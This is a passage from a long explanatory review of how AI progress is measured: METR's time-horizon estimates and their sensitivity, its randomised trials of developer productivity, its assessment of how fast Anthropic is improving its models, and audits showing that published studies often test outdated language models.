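In a note for METR later that month, Alexander Barry examined how other reasonable choices would change the estimates. The oddest result came from changing Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, which was better than it had really done. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, as one would expect of a more reliable model.

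A few tasks could matter just as much. When Barry excluded the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop came from a few public problems in optimising machine-learning code, a kind of work it was generally good at. Leaked answers could explain such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

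Task lengths are also uncertain. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four. METR therefore probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks that appear longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though Barry could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

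Other corrections would raise horizons instead. METR ignores people's failed attempts, although giving up after three hours is some evidence that a task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by no more than 10% in any version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor does not affect the growth rate.

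The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any one horizon, unless METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. In that case, their times would make those tasks look too short, and the real growth in horizons would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this. Estimated lengths pose a similar problem because they are concentrated among the longest tasks, which most affect recent models' horizons.

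### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose.

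A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. This mostly affects GPT-4-era models. Six of them had horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their revised estimates fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

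Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so METR's chart has been a good record of how models compare on this suite, even where the number of minutes was misleading. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, which they regard as an empirical finding. Lewis (2026) goes further, arguing in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius. If that is right, a straight line on METR's chart shows that horizons grow exponentially but not that capability does.

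The time a task takes a human can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. METR found only a weak relationship between the two on tasks that involved understanding video, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. OpenAI found that models did no worse on the better-paid jobs in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, although pay ought to reflect the hours involved. Kwa wrote that he still did not know why.

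Version 1.1 contained no tasks over 30 hours, so its results cannot show whether difficulty rises from week-long to month-long tasks as much as the fitted line implies. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, which is a reason for caution about extending the line.

### Horizons measured inside companies

A day after METR's November update, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons expected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model as of 1 September, Naam gives an expected horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes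 for Google.

The longer horizons in this comparison are extrapolations from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements, and 26.7 hours is close to the length of the longest task in version 1.1. Even with the slope of 0.6 used above, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, more than three work weeks. If the later report of about one work week for GPT-6 Astra refers to a 50% horizon, it suggests that the extrapolation was too high. Part of Naam's gap is probably an error in the conversion.

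Impossible requests might account for some of the rest, though Naam responds to this objection. People at work sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, whereas METR removes broken tasks when it finds them. If 15% of requests at every length are impossible, the agent with a 4-hour horizon must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all requests. Its 80% horizon then falls from 48 minutes to about 10, even though the agent hasn't changed. The 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible requests, so comparing 50% horizons would be fairer.

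The gap is probably still real. METR has reported since its first paper that agents do worse on "messier" tasks, and it later found that they score substantially lower when people judge all of their work instead of running an automatic check. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A 33-fold difference falls within that range, and Naam credits METR with understanding the problem. Naam's criticism applies less to METR than to forecasters who treat its trend as a prediction of what AI will do in workplaces.

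Naam and METR differ more seriously about how fast horizons grow. METR found that horizons in other fields were longer or shorter than in software but rose at similar exponential rates, which would make the trend useful even where the level is wrong. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, progress on METR's tasks will become a steadily worse proxy for progress at work. However, four months is a short period, and as agents improve, employees may give them harder work of the same length, which would hide some of the progress.

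### Whether the measure failed

The time-horizon measure continued to work well after the arrival of reasoning models and agents, the two shifts that caused trouble for several other AI tests. METR had always tested a model together with a scaffold, so it did not have to change the measure when models began to use tools well. The scaffold affected the results somewhat. When METR moved the first suite to new software for running evaluations, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, but these changes were well within the confidence intervals.

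In early 2026, the measure failed mostly in its scale. METR had enough long tasks for a model with a one-hour horizon but not for one with a twelve-hour horizon. It noticed quickly and published a warning, and its wide confidence intervals already showed the problem. Recalibrating the measure took about a year, from the November 2025 report of work on longer tasks to the release of the new suite. The cost of people's time explains much of the delay. To time three professionals on a 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for 120 hours of skilled work and might still get no successful attempt.

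Adding longer tasks will not fix every problem with the measure. When METR began, tasks that a program could mark were a reasonable sample of what agents found hard, because agents struggled with long tasks of any kind. Agents have since improved most on the tasks a program can mark, so success on those is now weaker evidence of how well they do other work. METR has added tasks that people must judge, which is a step towards reclassification and will probably matter more than another few dozen long programming problems.

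The definition of a time horizon becomes unclear when horizons reach months. The tasks in the suites Kwa discussed were all self-contained, and none involved working with a person over several exchanges, but most projects that take people months involve colleagues, managers and changing instructions. METR therefore could not say whether an agent with a three-year horizon would need the feedback a human employee gets in that time.

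In January 2026 Kwa still defended two results of the original paper as the most important: horizons were doubling every six to seven months, and they would reach a month of work (167 hours) in 2030. Both now look too slow. A model with a 40-hour horizon is about two doublings away from 167 hours, which would take a little over seven months at 3.6 months per doubling. For tasks that a program can mark, METR's chart understated the pace, and people who doubted it because the line looked too steep were more wrong than the chart was.

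## METR's experiment on programmers' productivity after coding agents spread

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps skilled people finish real work sooner. METR's time horizon does not measure this, because it covers only what an agent can finish by itself.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them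 $150 an hour.

The trial measured

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1

Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted it because the tasks in the AI group happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

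Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best, which suggests that a newcomer to the same project might have benefited from it. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up even these developers. They had early signs that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution, though without all the tests and documentation it needed.

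### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. They submitted over 800 tasks from 143 projects. By then, agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source programmers.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
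| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Programmers who take 18% less time per task finish about 22% more tasks per hour. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no gain. But when METR (2026) published the results in February, it called the data unreliable and thought the true gain was probably larger.

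The design assumed that developers would let a coin flip decide whether they could use AI on any task they planned to do, but many no longer would. Some refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those in the trial told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

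To illustrate the effect of withholding tasks, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six of them would take nine hours each and the other four would take two hours each.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 | 62 | −38% |
| Six ordinary tasks and two of the others | 80 | 58 | −28% |
| Six ordinary tasks only | 60 | 54 | −10% |

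The AI is equally useful in every row. A fair coin flip cannot correct the error because it only divides the tasks the developer submitted. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which could explain some of the reluctance. A developer who spent 20 hours on a task instead of two would have earned an extra $2,700 at the old rate but $900 at the new one. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, and the developers it quotes complain about working without AI, not about money. But the pay and the tools changed together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. To do that, METR would have had to offer different rates to different developers at the same time.

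Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. If they counted the waiting time, AI would look too slow. Others said the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. METR judged these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks, but they make it harder to be sure that its estimates are too low.

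A milder form of the selection problem may have affected the first trial too. Becker and colleagues listed, as one possible explanation for its results, that people who relied heavily on AI might have been less likely to take part. They found no clear evidence either way.

### How people kept citing the 2025 result

METR published its doubts six months after starting the second trial, but the first trial's figure continued to circulate. In July 2026, more than a year after that trial ended, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%", 2026) repeated it. The headline also slightly misstated the result, since taking 19% longer means completing 16% fewer tasks per hour.

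The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) used the 2025 result to argue that developers who felt more productive in 2026 were probably mistaken. It reported that METR could not repeat the study but left out the estimates from the second trial. It also cited evidence that doesn't depend on METR, such as a statement by Uber's chief operating officer that heavy spending on AI had not produced a measurable increase in projects.

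*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, August 2026) also cites the 19% slowdown, alongside field experiments in which developers with AI completed 26% more tasks a week. Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI helps with new code and helps less, or does harm, in mature projects. In the second trial, the new recruits' projects included smaller and younger ones, yet their estimated gain was smaller than the returning developers'. This is only slight evidence against the conjecture, because the intervals are so wide.

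Other people made the opposite mistake of claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected in April to posts making this claim. The posts used the estimate for ten returning developers but left out METR's warning about it.

The first trial also found that developers misjudged their own speed. This finding may be less outdated than the trial's other result, because better tools don't obviously help people estimate how long a task would have taken without them.

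### Surveys, transcripts and company records

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes some minor tasks so quick that people start doing them. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though it adds little to the project.

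Respondents also estimated that in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown, AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3. The trial involved different people doing different work, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

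These weaknesses matter because AI companies use staff surveys to judge risk. Anthropic cited one in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the survey weak evidence for it, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

METR also tried to estimate time savings from records of past work. In January 2026, seven of its technical staff produced 5,305 transcripts of work with Claude Code. A language model read them and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had spent. The person with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, and a trial that times tasks one after another could miss the effect of doing so.

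METR (2026) treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity. The language model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones, and more often too high than too low. Transcripts also leave out work done without AI. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall gain of 2.5 times rather than four. The transcripts contain only tasks that people chose to give to AI, which biases the figures upward. The trial had the opposite bias, because developers kept the tasks that suited AI best out of it.

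Company records can cover far more people. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared how work changed at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but firms' software output rose by less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions, so a study that timed only the coding would miss it.

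### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a company-wide study of whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, rather than how quickly anyone completed a task. From mid-August to late October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

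METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

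Much also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could fit a pattern of steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. That pattern is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR gave other factors a larger role in late 2025. Taken literally, 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration means that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, or about 1.3 times with the lower estimate of 1.4.

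Readers can't check the reasons for the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and several key measures, saying that these could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they relied on redacted evidence. It acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

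Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), but it depends on them for access. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so it is less likely to have read its expectations into the data.

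The estimate bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts. The public figures are compatible with this claim, but they also include speedups well below twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

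Cotra also estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double the pace of overall progress. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, the work must increase by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because ideas get harder to find.

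The result is sensitive to the assumption of equal importance. If researchers' work had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range before the last step would be 2.7 to 4.8 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, but METR's first trial gives good reason not to treat such reports as confirmation. Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and inferred that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. This inference assumes the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it.

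### What a randomised trial can still show

Measuring the effect of AI requires some estimate of what would have happened without it, and each method gets this differently.

| Method | Source of the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second randomised trial | Tasks that chance assigned to no AI | 4% to 18% less time |
| Survey | Workers' own estimates | 1.4 to 2 times the value |
| Transcripts | A language model's estimates | 1.5 to 13 times faster on tasks done with AI |
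| Company records | Firms that adopted AI at other times | More coding, with a smaller rise in output |
| Anthropic assessment | The company's earlier progress | Models improving about twice as fast |

The methods measure different things, so their results can all be right. Only a randomized trial uses chance to decide which tasks are done with AI, which is why it could show that developers were wrong about their own speed. The Anthropic assessment has the advantage of covering everything the company did, including work with several agents at once and tasks nobody would have attempted before. But it had no similar company working without AI for comparison. If Anthropic's models improved faster because it began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suggests, comparing the company with its own past would not reveal that.

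METR has considered several ways to fix the trial. It could run shorter experiments at higher pay, or assign fixed tasks so that developers could not hold any back, though these tasks would be less like their normal work. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but it would probably drive away more of the people who rely on AI most, and METR would need more developers to get an equally precise estimate. The cost also rises as agents improve, because METR has to pay for the hours developers spend working without AI. At $150 an hour, the task that one developer expected to take two hours with AI and 20 without would cost $300 with AI and $3,000 without.

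## Published studies that test older models

METR repeated its trial when programmers' tools changed, but most researchers who test AI publish a study once and don't repeat it. Developers replace language models every few months, so a doctor who wants to know whether these models can diagnose patients may rely on an article about one that few people still use. Journals suit subjects that change more slowly. A drug, for example, is the same molecule at the end of a three-year trial as it was at the start, so the result still applies to what pharmacists sell.

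Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far published research lags behind new models. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT", and found 112,303. They then used a language model, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. The audit compares five fields (medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning), but its totals also include papers from other fields. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the search found about 60% of the relevant papers on two large topics, and the papers it missed don't seem to have tested newer models.

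### How far behind the tested models were

For each paper, the audit calculates

gap = C_best − C_tested

C_tested is the Epoch Capabilities Index score of the best model the paper tested, and C_best is the score of the best model publicly available on the day of the test. The gap excludes the journal's publication delay, so a paper that tested the best model available at the time has a gap of zero even if it took two years to appear.

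The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate it, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was roughly ten months behind. The gap ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education, and 17.2% of all the papers had tested the best model available.

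The gap grew by about 4.07 points a year, but not steadily. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The 2023 figure is exactly the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and many researchers that year were testing GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was already available. By 2024 GPT-4 had become the most common choice, and the gap nearly closed. Reasoning models then raised the top scores faster, while GPT-4 remained the most common choice until late 2025. Much of the widening therefore probably came from researchers being slow to follow the shift to reasoning models, rather than from gradual drift.

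### Missing dates and unnamed versions

The size of the gap depends heavily on two assumptions. Only 18.4% of the full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could read state when the test took place. For the other papers, they assumed it was 180 days before publication. Many papers also name only "ChatGPT", which has run on different models over time, and Gringras and Salahshoor assumed this meant GPT-3.5. The table shows how the median changes with other assumptions.

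| Assumption | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
| Tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state the test date | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" means GPT-4o once that model was available | 9.01 |
| No papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best OpenAI model it offered at the time | 2.21 |

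Researchers who state a test date may also choose models more carefully, so the 3.52 doesn't necessarily apply to everyone else. But the 180 days the audit assumes between testing and publication is probably too short for journal articles. In a sample analysed in *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026), journals took a median of 137 days to publish a manuscript after receiving it. That would leave about six weeks to run the test, analyse the results and write the paper. If most tests took place earlier than the audit assumes, 10.45 points overstates how far the tested models were behind the best ones available at the time. The 14.84 is more relevant to readers because it approximates how outdated a paper was on the day it came out.

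Assuming that "ChatGPT" means GPT-3.5 also inflates the gap. Gringras and Salahshoor found 189 papers that used only "ChatGPT" in the abstract but specified the model in the full text. The assumption made the gap too large for 119 of them and made no difference for the other 70. Assuming the newest model would also be wrong, because 46 of the 75 such tests run after GPT-4o came out used an older model.

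The gap stays positive under every assumption in the table, so the lag is well established, but its size is not. Using a language model to read the papers adds some further uncertainty. Two people checked a sample, and their agreement on which model a paper mainly tested was 0.681, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The audit's protocol required work to stop if agreement fell below 0.80, but it was miscalculated as 0.896, so the work continued. Gringras and Salahshoor later replaced the coders' judgement with a mechanical rule that picks the highest-scoring model the language model lists for each paper.

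### Older models, cheaper models and unreported settings

A paper can fall behind in three ways, which the audit tracks separately. It may test an older model after better ones have come out. It may test a cheaper model from the same family, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. Or it may leave out the settings, so readers can't tell how much of the model's ability the test brought out.

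The evidence on cheaper siblings is the weakest. Among 4,014 papers that tested a model with a better sibling, the median difference between the two was 12.63 points, but it had to be positive because the audit counted only papers where a better sibling existed. In 2,588 of these papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, although GPT-3.5 is the previous generation rather than a cheap version of GPT-4. The pair qualifies because the dates assigned to the two versions are exactly 90 days apart, which is the limit for siblings. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is a day earlier, and using it disqualifies the pair and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

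Only 36 of 3,052 papers report every setting that applied to their model, although the share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026. Of 524 full texts on models that can reason at length, 21.2% state whether reasoning was on, compared with 2.2% of abstracts on such models. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools state whether the model had any. Such omissions can hide large differences in performance, as GPT-6 Astra's results under different scaffolds showed.

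Several small shortcomings may also add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine factors, including the model's tier, its reasoning mode, its tools and its scaffold. If each factor leaves a share g of the performance, the share that remains is

G = g₁ × g₂ × … × g₉

Nine factors at 95% leave 0.95⁹, or 63%. Nine at 90% leave only 39%, although a reviewer might forgive any one of them.

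A worked example starts with Claude Opus 4.6, which repaired 80.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and applies nine downgrades that reduce the predicted score to 9.9%. Only three of the nine come from comparisons on that benchmark, and each of those also changes the model. For example, the step labelled "reasoning" replaces Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4. The example illustrates how losses could compound, but it can't isolate the effect of the settings alone.

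Multiplying the factors is a simplification because it assumes that each one has the same proportional effect whatever the others are. The worked example gives the scaffold a factor of 0.53 and tools 0.69, which together leave 37%. But a model with no scaffold may have no way to use tools, so removing them as well would make no difference and 53% would remain. Multiplication can also underestimate a loss. A model that can check a sum either by reasoning at length or by running code might lose little without one of these but a lot without both.

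### From one model to "AI"

An outdated test does less harm if readers know what it tested. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about 52.5% of abstracts (confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about AI or language models in general. The odds of such a conclusion rose by 23% a year, which would raise a share of 50% to about 55% in one year. In their hypothetical example, researchers test GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and conclude that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it.

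The audit also tested whether discouraging results tend to come from weaker models, which would mean that old models were making the literature too pessimistic. It didn't find this pattern. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions than in papers with positive ones, and the confidence interval, from −0.79 to 0.20, includes zero. The audit therefore doesn't support dismissing negative findings as the product of weaker models. It also doesn't rule out a pessimistic bias, because a paper can reach a favourable conclusion about an old model and still understate what a newer one would do.

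A large gap between the tested model and newer ones does not make a study's result wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any study with a better model, and they point out that their hypothetical diagnosis study might still report failure if it were rerun with one.

### Medical studies

Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, checked 159 papers in leading medical journals against a reporting checklist. According to Gringras and Salahshoor's summary, 96.9% of the papers gave the model's version and 50.9% gave the date of the queries, but only 6.3% reported whether the model had access to the web, which could change its answers. Gringras and Salahshoor also summarise a 2026 review by Chen and colleagues, which screened nearly 13,000 records and found 4,609 clinical evaluations. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials,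 and 65.7% of the models tested came from OpenAI.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured how old the models were in papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, which neither audit did. From 11,628 records, the researchers selected those that named a model in the title or abstract, then counted the time from the newest named model's release to the paper's publication. The average rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in spring 2026.

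Some increase was inevitable because there were hardly any old chat models to test in early 2023. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the average would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of model families. Switching to newer families prevented a little over half of that increase.

In Gabashvili's figures for 1,845 publications, mostly journal articles, the newest model tested was a median of 557 days old in 2025 and 531 days old in 2026. The median doesn't reflect changes among the oldest cases, though, and the age that a quarter of publications exceeded rose from 819 days to 1,048. The typical paper may have stopped falling further behind while a minority of researchers went on testing models from 2023.

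### Slow journals and old choices

Publication delay does not fully explain the lag. Gabashvili examined 545 journal articles that gave the date on which the journal received the manuscript. On that date, the median age of the newest model in each article was already 299 days. Of the articles published after the developer had released a successor to that model, 80.6% had also reached the journal after the successor's release.

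This probably understates the journals' share of the delay. A manuscript that one journal rejects may spend months in review before another receives it, and those months count as time before submission. Preprints, which authors post online without peer review, avoid this problem. The models they tested were a median of 218 days old at posting. After adjusting for the year and how she found each paper, Gabashvili estimated that these models were 109 days newer than those in journal manuscripts at receipt. Researchers who post preprints may also work faster or choose newer models, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to peer review.

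Randomised trials, which should give the strongest evidence, tested some of the oldest models. In the records that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined, the median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. About 62% of the trials used a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other research. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the lag comes from researchers' choice of models rather than the length of trials.

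That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands. Suppose a team began a trial of GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was a natural choice, and published in 2025. The trial would count as a study of a discontinued family because it took two years. Limiting the comparison to families still in development therefore excludes many of the slow trials, and it left only 22 trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also put "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5, and half of the trials that named a model did not specify its version. Some of those trials may have used a newer model under the old name.

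Cost may matter too. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that researchers without a budget for the best models use cheap or free ones, but they did not measure this. Because human marking takes time, Gabashvili checked whether studies that used it tested older models. The median model age was 314.5 days with human marking and 261 days with computer marking. Only 60 studies used human marking, so the adjusted age of their models could have been anywhere from 21% lower to 69% higher than in the computer-marked studies.

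### When newer models change the answer

Researchers rarely find out whether a published conclusion still holds for the next model. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. In 35 of them, at least one of the model families tested already had a successor when the study came out. Researchers had clearly rerun at least one test with a newer model in only three of the 40. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these counts aren't estimates for the whole field.

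METR repeated its productivity trial with newer tools, and the estimated slowdown became an estimated speedup, though the second trial's data were too unreliable to settle the question. According to the company figures that Iacono cites, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and GPT-5 solved 74.9%. A researcher who tested GPT-4o in May 2024 could have correctly concluded that language models fail at most real bug repairs, but that conclusion would have been wrong by August 2025. The prompts and tools differed between the two tests, so the models themselves don't account for all of the improvement.

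Iacono separates the age of a model from the "currency" of a claim, meaning how well the evidence still supports the claim after the technology changes. Scores, rankings and statements that AI can't do something are the most likely to go out of date. Newer models may still make the same kinds of mistakes, even if they make fewer of them. Findings about people, such as whether students trust a chatbot's answers, often change more slowly, though they still depend partly on the model.

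This distinction is a good reason to think a study can still be useful after a delay. Prasad, a doctor who writes about medical evidence, called a comparison of medical AI tools "already obsolete" when it was published in June 2026, because its latest tests dated from February. If the purpose was to choose the most accurate product that month, he may have been right. But a finding that doctors overlook a certain kind of AI error could be useful years later.

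### A checklist for reporting tests

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI, with 13 items in four groups.

| Group | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version; provider and means of access; dates of the test |
| Context | The model's tier and why they chose it; whether they claim to describe the best AI, AI in common use or one tier; any human or other comparison |
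| Settings | Whether reasoning was on; reasoning effort; tools and web search; scaffold; prompts |
| Interpretation | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

The core items are the exact model version, the kind of AI the paper claims to describe, and whether reasoning was on. Journals would reject a paper without review if it lacked any core item that applied to it. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that reporting all three would add about two sentences to a typical paper. The separate document that specifies the checklist has a different rule: journals would reject papers that lack the version or the test date. The two rules have yet to be reconciled. Including the date seems wise, since four-fifths of full texts omit it and this omission makes the audit's own main result so uncertain.

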